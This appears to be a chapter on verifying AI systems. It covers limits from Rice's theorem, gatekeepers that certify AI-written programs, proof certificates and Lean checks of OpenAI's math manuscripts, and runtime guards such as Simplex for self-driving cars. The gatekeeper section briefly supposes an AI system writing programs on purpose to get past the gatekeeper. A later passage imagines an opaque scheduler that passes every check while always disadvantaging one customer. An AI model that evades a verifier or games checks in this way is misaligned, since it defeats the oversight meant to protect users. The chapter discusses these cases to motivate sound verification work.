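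### Rice's theorem

Even if specifications and world models were perfect, a verifier might not be able to check every program. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the prediction is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted.

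In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof turns a checker for such a property into a checker for stopping. Take the property of ever opening a certain valve:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever open the valve.
2. Choose any program M and any input. Write a new program that first runs M on that input, without doing anything visible, and opens the valve if M stops.
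3. The new program opens the valve if M stops and never opens it if M runs for ever. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether M stops, which Turing proved that no checker can always do.

For another property, the programmer changes what the new program does after M stops. A program that runs for ever without doing anything visible either has the property or lacks it. The programmer chooses a program for which the opposite is true and makes the new program behave like that one once M stops.

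The theorem applies to what programs do, not to their text, so a checker can easily tell whether a program contains a particular instruction. Engineers can also still prove things about particular programs, as with the island's battery, but no single method gives the right answer for every program.

### No finite rulebook is complete

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this reasoning to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. He considers three rules separately:

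- *Safety*: the program never opens a safe.
- *Confidentiality*: its published report reads the same whichever of two secret memos it receives.
- *Response*: every customer eventually gets an answer.

The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and it has no time limit. Each verdict must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each of the three rules, at least one rulebook must be incomplete or contain mistakes.

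For the safety rule, only one of the rulebooks fails. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, that number is a certificate, because a machine can check it by running the program for 5,000 steps. The gatekeeper can therefore catch every unsafe program eventually, but it can't clear every safe one. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is short and legible, but certifying that it is safe would mean proving the conjecture.

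Both rulebooks fail for confidentiality and response. Two reports that have matched so far may differ in the next line, and if one has stopped, the program may have leaked the secret or may only be slow. Similarly, an unanswered customer may get an answer later, and no finite record covers every future customer. Pérez-Acle shows that certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of visible events is enough to place a program in that category. He therefore advises rule writers to ask for something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

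Making the rulebook longer doesn't help. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, someone can write a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that it doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook never does that, so no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

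The theorem depends on three conditions. The assistant must be able to write any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The rule must be about visible behaviour, and every verdict must rest on evidence a machine can check. Opening the safe stands for a precisely defined event, so defining harm is a separate difficulty that the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem's condition about unlimited computation excludes a neural network that takes in a fixed number of values and finishes in a fixed number of steps. Pérez-Acle notes that exact answers are possible for restricted systems of this kind. When verifiers fail on vision transformers, it is because the check requires too much computation.

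Real programs run on finite computers, often with a time limit, so the questions can be answered, but answering them can take a lot of computation. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can be both always right and much faster than this on every program, because a program can use the hour to run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Limited memory helps just as little, because the number of possible states doubles with each bit, much as the number of cases in a ReLU network can double with each unit.

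Programs that cause this trouble seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the longest programs for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but running them for 128 steps missed none. This is encouraging for ordinary coding mistakes, but not for an AI system trying to get past the gatekeeper, because that system wouldn't write its programs at random.

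### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

The standard reply to such theorems is that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. It can refuse any program that arrives without a proof of safety, without having to determine whether that program is safe. Pérez-Acle accepts this and shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. One working example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

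However, the gatekeeper also rejects useful programs. The simplest safe policy is to reject every program that contains the forbidden instruction, even if the program could never reach it. Pérez-Acle applied this policy to every possible machine of a very simple type. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, a policy of rejecting any machine that publishes at all admitted 35.3 and 10.9 per cent respectively. These policies are deliberately crude, and exact answers were possible for machines this small. Better methods admit far more programs in some cases. Among all valid programs of up to four instructions, using a small set of registers and constants, his certificate methods cleared 98.2 per cent for safety and made no mistakes. But if programs can perform any computation, any gatekeeper that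 never admits an unsafe program will reject infinitely many safe ones.

A programmer can often rewrite a refused program in a form that is easier to prove safe. For example, a loop that runs until it finds an answer might become a loop that runs at most 1,000 times, although the new program will fail on the occasional request that needs more. Refusing a program is safe only if people can manage without it. The island's verifier can refuse a command because the backup rule always provides an acceptable alternative, but a hospital that refuses a program for allocating ambulances must still find another way to allocate them.

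### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple launched the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable gatekeeper.

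Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have paid for a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without ARIA's help. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026 that ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work into tools that AI agents are to use to write models, specifications and proofs on a large scale.

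The agency also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls equipment such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to the same rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

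Secure software suits formal proof better than a power grid does, because much of what engineers need to model is itself code. Even Dickson expects verifying code to remain worthwhile. But ARIA gave different reasons for the change. Dalrymple said that results come faster in information technology and that AI was leaving less time to make a difference. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections, including those that power grids and water systems use.

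Ammann still lists energy systems among the later applications, though the programme is due to end in 2027. She expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Part of the programme therefore funds work to help people write and check these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

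## Can a small trusted program check what an opaque model produces?

Ammann's plan for ARIA leaves the search for proofs to AI agents whose workings may be opaque to everyone. This can work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. If the two primes had several hundred digits each, a phone could still multiply them in a moment, but no published method could recover them from their product in a lifetime on ordinary computers.

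The pair of factors is a certificate that the answer is right, and a simple program can check it whether the factors came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess. If a network proposes 87 × 99, the checker rejects it because the product is 8,613, not the number being factored. A bad network may leave its user without an answer, but the checker will reject any wrong answer it produces.

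### A schedule, and a proof that none is shorter

A claim that no better answer exists needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose the delivery firm has five robots and two chargers, and each charger fully charges one robot before starting the next. Two robots need 6 hours each and three need 5 hours each. An opaque scheduling program assigns the two 6-hour robots to one charger and the three 5-hour robots to the other, so charging takes 15 hours. It labels this schedule the shortest possible.

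The checker can easily confirm the schedule itself, since every robot appears once and the chargers run for 12 and 15 hours. The claim about all other schedules is harder. The robots need 27 hours of charging altogether, or 13.5 per charger, which doesn't rule out a schedule of 14 hours. But the scheduler can supply a certificate with two steps:

1. With five robots and two chargers, one charger must take at least three robots.
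2. Any three robots need at least 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 hours on one charger.

Every schedule therefore takes at least 15 hours. A checker could also have tried all 32 ways of assigning five robots to two chargers. For 50 robots there are about 10¹⁵ ways, but a certificate might still be only a few lines long.

Nobody has proved that finding such answers must be slow. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the model's output so that experts could begin to work out what it means. If the disproof is correct, some searches may be faster than computer scientists assumed. Certificates would remain useful, because a fast program can still give wrong answers.

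### Solvers that output proofs

Many scheduling programs are solvers, conventional programs that search through combinations and rule out whole groups at once. They don't learn from data, but users can't follow their millions of search steps either. Demirović cites many documented cases of even well-established solvers reporting incorrect results. If a solver reports that no timetable meets a hospital's requirements, the requirements may be impossible to meet, or the solver may have a bug.

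He therefore wants solvers to supply certificates. In his example, x and z can each be 0 or 1, y can be 0, 1 or 2, and the solver reports that no combination meets all six conditions. The certificate divides the combinations into three cases. In each case, two of the conditions cannot both be met, whichever value z takes.

| Case | This condition requires z to be at least 1 | This condition requires z to be at most 0 |
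|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y = 2 | 2x − y + 2z ≥ 0 | 2x − y − 2z ≥ −2 |
| x = 0, y = 0 or 1 | 2x + y + 2z ≥ 2 | 2x + y − 2z ≥ 0 |
| x = 1 | −2x + y + 2z ≥ 2 | −2x + y − 2z ≥ 0 |

Demirović writes this out in 17 steps, each using one condition, the permitted values or earlier steps. The certificate also partly explains the failure. For example, it shows that letting z take larger whole numbers wouldn't help.

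Recording every step of a real search would take too much time and memory, and many steps turn out to be irrelevant. The solver therefore notes only the main dead ends, such as "x = 0 and y = 2 is impossible". Afterwards, another program discards the notes the proof doesn't need and fills in the reasoning for the rest. Neither program has to be free of bugs, because the checker examines the finished certificate. Demirović concedes that a large certificate may be hard for a person to understand. In that case the user knows the answer is right but not really why.

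### Proof assistants and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A proof assistant does the same for mathematics in general. Users write proofs in a formal language, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Lean, a popular proof assistant, includes a lot of software that helps people and AI systems construct proofs. Errors in that software do little harm, because every finished proof has to pass the kernel, a much smaller program that applies the basic rules of logic. Reviewers also have to check that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap.

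Two OpenAI releases from 2026 show the difference such a check makes. In February, *Our First Proof submissions* presented a model's written attempts at ten research-level problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. This time OpenAI had helped write the proofs in Lean, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

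The release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

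OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

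If a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can confirm that the theorem is true by reading its statement and definitions and running the checker. Otherwise someone has to follow the whole argument, and some arguments are barely readable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, which are the majority.

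Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. The company did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it, and has said it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

Formalising a proof can take a lot of work, though sometimes less than finding it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on open mathematical problems, calls formalising a breakthrough "essentially an entirely separate project" that may take enormous effort. For its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI said the model needed about 88 hours to find a proof and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

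### A correct proof of something else

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the accompanying paper may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, the false version gives −1 where the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have thought the written argument was sound.

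Bastounis and his colleagues found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. One step of OpenAI's paper limits the size of a function by using four more derivatives (rates of change) of another function than the result contains. The closest statement in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different method. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

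This matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's methods, since they would be relying on steps that no program has checked, but it hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is even harder than predicting whether programs stop. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a universal method but doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking one translation.

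A wrongly stated theorem is more dangerous, as with the hospital's rule about logging in. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. A programmer who used them for bank balances could prove that no payment makes a balance negative. The proof would be valid, but a customer with £3 who paid £5 would still be overdrawn. Lean can't detect this kind of error. It also can't determine whether a theorem is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out about the October release.

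### Certificates for controllers

A controller makes decisions for as long as its machine runs, so checking a single answer isn't enough. Engineers may want a guarantee that the machine will always settle into a certain state, such as a robot driving straight along the middle of a footpath. A Lyapunov function can provide one. It gives every state of the machine a number V, rather like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl, and must meet two main conditions:

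- V is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else.
- From any other state, V falls at every step.

If V and the machine's motion also vary without sudden jumps, and V grows without limit far from the target, the machine will approach the target from any starting point.

Suppose a neural network steers the robot. Let d be the robot's distance from the middle of the path in centimetres, and s its sideways drift. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the steering changes them at each step as follows:

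next d = 0.5d + s

next s = 0.5s

The distance alone can't serve as V. A robot in the middle of the path with a drift of 1 will be 1 centimetre away from it after the next step, so its distance rises before it falls. But V = d² + 4s² works. For this robot, V falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1.25. To check every state at once, an engineer can calculate how much V falls in one step:

V − next V = 0.75(d − ⅔s)² + (5/3)s²

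Squares are never negative, so V always falls unless d and s are both 0. V started at 4 and never rises, so d² can never exceed 4. The certificate therefore also proves that the robot always stays within 2 centimetres of the middle.

Most machines are too complicated for anyone to find V by hand, so Ammann suggests training a second neural network to calculate it. In one version, the training program tries many states and adjusts the weights wherever V fails to fall. A verifier then looks for states that violate the conditions, and the program trains the network further on any the verifier finds. The second network can be as opaque as the first, because the guarantee depends only on whether the conditions hold.

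But the checker isn't always small. Multiplying two factors takes a few lines of code, but checking a learned V means proving a property of a neural network for every state in a region, the same kind of problem verifiers faced with ACAS Xu and the vision transformers. Like the proof for the island's battery, the guarantee also depends on an accurate model, so it wouldn't cover a robot sliding on ice if the equations of motion assumed a dry path.

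### Software that comes with a proof

Certificates could also let people use programs written by AI without reading them. For example, a company might ask an AI system for a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for lists of every length. If the checker rejects the proof, the system can use the error message to try again.

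Proof checking makes an unreliable programmer much more useful. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a correct program with a valid proof, 60 attempts would give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and the checker would identify it. Without the checker, it would be hard to tell which of the 60 programs worked. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because a system that can't find a proof on one attempt may fail on all of them.

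AI systems already write many machine-checked proofs in mathematics. On Lean's leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, the top system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. But that doesn't show how well it would handle a large program, for which someone also has to specify what all the parts should do. Ammann says that verification hasn't kept up with the speed at which AI agents now write code. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, which reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task she estimates would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

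Ammann also warns that a customer needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system they are using. If a supplier proves that one version of a program is correct and then installs another, the proof is still valid but doesn't protect the customer.

### Turning a network into a program

Engineers can sometimes extract a readable program from a trained network and check the program instead. This is easiest with a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Suppose such a network has learned to report whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and its hidden state is a single number. An engineer records this number on many sequences and finds that it is always close to 0.1 or 0.9. Reading a 1 moves it from one value to the other, and reading a 0 does not move it.

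The engineer can now write a program with two states, "even" and "odd", that starts at "even" and changes state at every 1. To show that it matches the network, a verifier has to prove four facts. If the hidden value is between 0 and 0.2, reading a 0 must keep it in that range, and reading a 1 must move it to between 0.8 and 1. The other two facts are the same with the ranges swapped. If the network also starts in the lower range and outputs "odd" only in the upper one, the program and the network give the same answer for sequences of every length.

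The engineer may not need that proof. If the program meets the specification, the firm can use it and discard the network, which served only to find the program. Extraction may therefore succeed even when the network's hidden values slowly drift and cause mistakes on long sequences, as long as the engineer recognises the rule behind those values.

The approach works only if the task has a short exact rule and the network has learned that rule in a form an engineer can recognise. The form is easy to recognise when the hidden state is a single number whose values fall into two clusters. A language model's hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody has found a small set of states that accounts for everything it writes.

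### Answers without an easy check

For many neural network tasks, nobody knows of a suitable certificate. If a network identifies the person in a photograph, no short calculation on the pixels can confirm the match. A second recognition network might give the same answer, but it could be making the same mistake, and people have no more reason to trust it than the first. They can confirm the match with evidence from outside the network, such as the person's passport.

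Advice is even harder to check, because its quality may depend on facts that the adviser doesn't have and on events years later. A program could check, for example, whether the monthly payments in a financial plan add up and stay within the client's income, but not whether the client will regret taking the loan.

Opacity can also matter when the checker works perfectly, if the task has more than one valid answer. In the charging example, the three robots that share a charger can go in any order without changing the total of 15 hours. A scheduling program that always put one customer's robot last would pass every check, so the customer would need another way to detect the pattern.

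## How can a machine contain the failure of a learned component?

A self-driving car can't prove that the road ahead is clear, and it has to act on its sensor data within a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore try to design the car to stay safe even when its neural networks make mistakes.

### Trusting the component or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of justifying confidence in such a machine. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers test, analyse and restrict the learned component until they can rely on it. From the dependability perspective, they assume little or nothing about the component and rely instead on guards around it, built from conventional software that they understand almost completely.

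Many designs fall between the two, because a guard may contain learned parts. Engineers can then put a simpler guard around that one, and so on, until the outermost guard has no learned parts. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs near the dependability end, because no feasible amount of testing can show that a network is reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs.

Some machines are easy to guard. A drone may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back, so the network that normally flies it needs no assurance. Engineers can also change a machine's job to make a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own track.

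### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed a general form of this design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to try out new control software on a running machine without endangering it. Simplex has three parts:

- *The capable controller* does the everyday work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to trust it.
- *The simple controller* keeps the machine safe, perhaps slowly or uncomfortably. Engineers have verified it.
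- *The monitor* decides which controller is in charge. Engineers have verified this part too.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Before the machine runs, engineers calculate its recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe. The monitor then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Read the machine's state from the sensors.
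2. Calculate the worst state that the capable controller could bring about before the next check.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, let the capable controller continue.
4. If it isn't, give control to the simple controller.
5. Return control only once the machine is well inside the region, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

The island's battery worked this way, with its backup rule as the simple controller. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the condition for a car's emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe states. This means that emergency braking from any safe state leaves the car in a safe state.

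A braking guard shows how engineers find the switching point. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes reduce its speed by 6 m/s every second, and they take effect half a second after the guard acts. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the car needs

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

It covers 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, so the guard must act when the obstacle is 43.3 metres away.

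A monitor that checks ten times a second has to switch slightly earlier, because the capable controller might accelerate between checks. If the controller can add 3 m/s every second, the car could be 2 metres closer by the next check and moving at 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch at about 46.5 metres.

Industry guidelines for unmanned aircraft endorse this kind of protection, known as runtime assurance. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that guards make a machine more complicated and can introduce new hazards. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause the car behind to hit it.

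### Partitioning memory and computing time

A guard is useful only if a fault in the network can't disable it. The delivery robot's brake could have its own computer, but extra computers add cost, weight and power consumption. Engineers therefore often run several programs on one computer and partition it, which means keeping each program's memory and computing time separate.

The operating system partitions memory by assigning each program its own range of addresses. The processor checks every read and write against a table of permitted ranges, which only the core of the operating system can change. If a bug makes the vision program try to write to the guard's memory, the processor blocks the write. The operating system can then restart the vision program while the guard keeps running with its data intact.

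A program can also cause harm by running for too long. Engineers prevent this with a fixed timetable. In a 50-millisecond cycle, for example, the guard might get the first 10 milliseconds and the other programs share the rest. A hardware timer interrupts each program when its turn ends, even if it hasn't finished.

The engineers must show that the guard always finishes within its turn, say in 8 milliseconds at most. They must also allow for the wait when a distance reading arrives just after the guard has started. The guard won't use that reading until the next cycle, about 50 milliseconds later, and may then need another 8 milliseconds to respond. The car travels about 1.2 metres in those 58 milliseconds, so the engineers must include them in the half-second delay.

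Even with separate memory and fixed turns, programs can interfere with each other through shared hardware. Processor cores that run at the same time often share a connection to memory, so a large network that moves a lot of data can slow down a guard on another core. Engineers have to limit this slowdown or allow for it in the guard's timetable. Bloomfield and Rushby count the mechanisms that keep parts of a system separate among the hardest engineering problems in computing, and want manufacturers to use only well-tested products for them.

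### When a guard depends on learned perception

Partitioning doesn't protect the guard from a wrong reading, just as isolating the delivery robot's brake didn't help with the glass door. The braking guard assumed an accurate distance. If it gets the distance from a learned sensor that overstates it by 10 metres, the reading will be 43.3 metres when the obstacle is only 33.3 metres away. The car uses up 10 metres during the delay, which leaves 23.3 metres for braking:

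impact speed = √(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) ≈ 11 m/s

The car hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h, although the guard's program has no bug and any proof about that program remains valid.

The engineers could add a margin of 10 metres and make the guard act at a reading of 53.3 metres. This works if the error never exceeds 10 metres, though the car will often brake earlier than necessary. But no margin helps if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, because the guard then has no distance to check.

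Bloomfield and Rushby explain the general difficulty by dividing a self-driving car's software into two parts. The perception system builds a world model, a constantly updated record of the road and the people and vehicles on it. The action system uses that model to decide how to drive. Conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe according to the model, but the action may still be unsafe if the model is wrong. Some researchers have proposed guards that keep a car out of unsafe situations or check its planned path against Chinese traffic laws. These guards rely on the car's world model, so they can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from it.

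Even when the sensors detect someone, the model can be wrong. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the classification from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, switched between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to bicycle, to unknown, and back to bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. With the braking in the example above, a car at 20 m/s needs a little over 2 seconds' warning to stop, and the Uber's sensors gave more than twice that.

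Engineers have since adopted better ways of combining sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure those methods either. They conclude that learned perception can't yet support an assured world model.

### Using different sensors

The most direct remedy is to give the guard a separate sensor that doesn't depend on the network, like the delivery robot's ultrasonic sensor. A car's guard could use radar with conventional software. But such a simple guard makes crude decisions. The main system may correctly identify a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can produce false radar reflections, so the guard might brake on an empty road.

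Forward collisions are also only one of many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also present the reply that, although accidents have many causes, a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve, so a small set of guards might cover most emergencies. This reply is partly convincing, but the guards would still have to detect each emergency in time and choose the right response.

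A guard with learned perception could detect danger earlier and respond more gently, for example by changing lanes before the car reached the box. If its network differs from the main one, it may detect a pedestrian whom the main network misses. But when the two disagree, the car has no simple way to tell which is right. Engineers also can't multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail unless they have reason to believe that the networks fail independently.

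Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining sensors by using a world model to predict what they should report next, and correcting the model when the prediction is wrong. Most perception systems instead start with an image and infer which objects produced it. If a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the large prediction error triggers a slower, more careful process, which may infer that an undetected vehicle is blocking the view, add that vehicle to the model and change lanes as a precaution. But if the sensors can't detect white lorries against clouds, the model won't contain any, and no prediction error will reveal a lorry before the car hits it.

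They therefore recommend several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. A station's control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings the plant back if it leaves its normal range, and a thoroughly assured shutdown system is the last resort. Because the limitation system resolves many problems first, the station needs fewer expensive emergency shutdowns. The table shows the same approach for a self-driving car. In the designs with a conventional backup, that backup doesn't use the learned world model.

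| Learned perception | Separate check on actions | Conventional backup | Whole system, according to Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | None | None | Not assured |
| One system | None | Yes | Can be assured, but the backup may be crude |
| One system | Uses the same world model | None | Can't be assured |
| One system | Uses the same world model | Yes | Can be assured, with fewer demands on the backup |
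| Two systems with separate models | Uses the second model | None | Can't be assured |
| Two systems sharing one model | Uses the shared model | None | Can be weakly assured |
| Two systems sharing one model | Uses the shared model | Yes | Assured, with still fewer demands on the backup |
| Two systems sharing one model | Uses the shared model | Several, for different conditions | Assured, with less disruptive backups |

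Every design in the table that offers more than weak assurance has a conventional backup. The learned layers make the backup's interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The verdicts also depend on the backup being able to handle the relevant hazards, which is much easier to establish for a drone in a fixed block of airspace than for a car in a city.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

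Engineers can also restrict where and when the machine works. The braking guard's operational design domain has to specify dry roads, because the calculation assumes that the brakes can reduce the car's speed by 6 m/s every second. If a wet road halves this, the car will need 76.7 metres to stop. If the guard still brakes at 43.3 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even with a perfect distance sensor.

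A lower speed limit makes the same sensor less dangerous. The reading of 43.3 metres was 30 per cent more than the true distance. At 10 m/s, the guard acts at a reading of 13.3 metres. If that reading is also 30 per cent too high, the obstacle will be about 10.3 metres away, and the car will hit it at roughly 6 m/s instead of 11, with less than a third of the energy.

However, the machine has to detect when it has left its permitted conditions. The American National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver assistance system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but the car may need a camera and a neural network to detect fog. That network will sometimes miss fog, and the car will then drive in conditions that its engineers' guarantee does not cover.

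Within the permitted conditions, a network may also encounter something new, such as a type of vehicle that didn't exist when the engineers collected their training pictures. The network can detect that an object is new only if it represents the object differently, internally, from familiar ones. But networks tend to learn only the distinctions their training requires. If all the vehicles in the training pictures had wheels, the network might never learn to represent wheels, and it could then mistake a vehicle without them for an ordinary car.

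The National Academies recommend that a machine respond cautiously when its perception is uncertain. If a car's camera can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until the camera can identify it. Rueß and Burton similarly propose attaching confidence levels to each object's position and movement. The guard could then brake for the nearest plausible position. This helps with blurred or distant objects, but less with mistakes the network makes with high confidence.

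Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the permitted conditions into smaller sets, or micro-ODDs, each with its own backup. In traffic, the car might use a forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras with conventional software to look further ahead, and slow down gradually. Another component would have to identify the current conditions and select the right backup. Its mistakes could disable the protection, so it needs assurance as well. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough for conventional software, or for a learned component that engineers have good reason to trust. This seems plausible for telling a motorway from a traffic jam, but less so for detecting fog or ice.

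### Safe states, and machines without one

In all these designs, the simple controller needs something safe to do. A factory robot can usually stop and wait for a technician. Rueß and Burton describe braking as a way for a car to reach a safe and controllable state, from which the driver may be able to take over.

A driverless car has nobody to take over. Where there is a driver, one who has been watching the road may respond quickly, but one who has been reading has to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. In the braking example, the car would reach the obstacle a little over 2 seconds after the guard has to act, so it must brake first and hand over control afterwards. Rueß and Burton count the lack of a dependable human fallback among the uncertainties of such systems.

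Whether a state is safe also depends on the situation. Stopping is sensible in a car park but dangerous on a level crossing. A stationary car can also block an ambulance, and the city of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Pulling over to the kerb is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but not if someone is trapped under the car. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car operated by Cruise, which then dragged the victim for several yards while trying to pull over.

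Some machines can't be made safe by switching them off. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing. Even a nuclear power station needs further work by its operators after an emergency shutdown begins. The simple controller in such a machine must keep performing the essential task. In an aircraft, it may have to fly to a runway and land, perhaps with damaged sensors. That takes much more software than applying a brake, so the controller is harder to keep simple and to verify.

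### Emergency brakes and runway alerts in service

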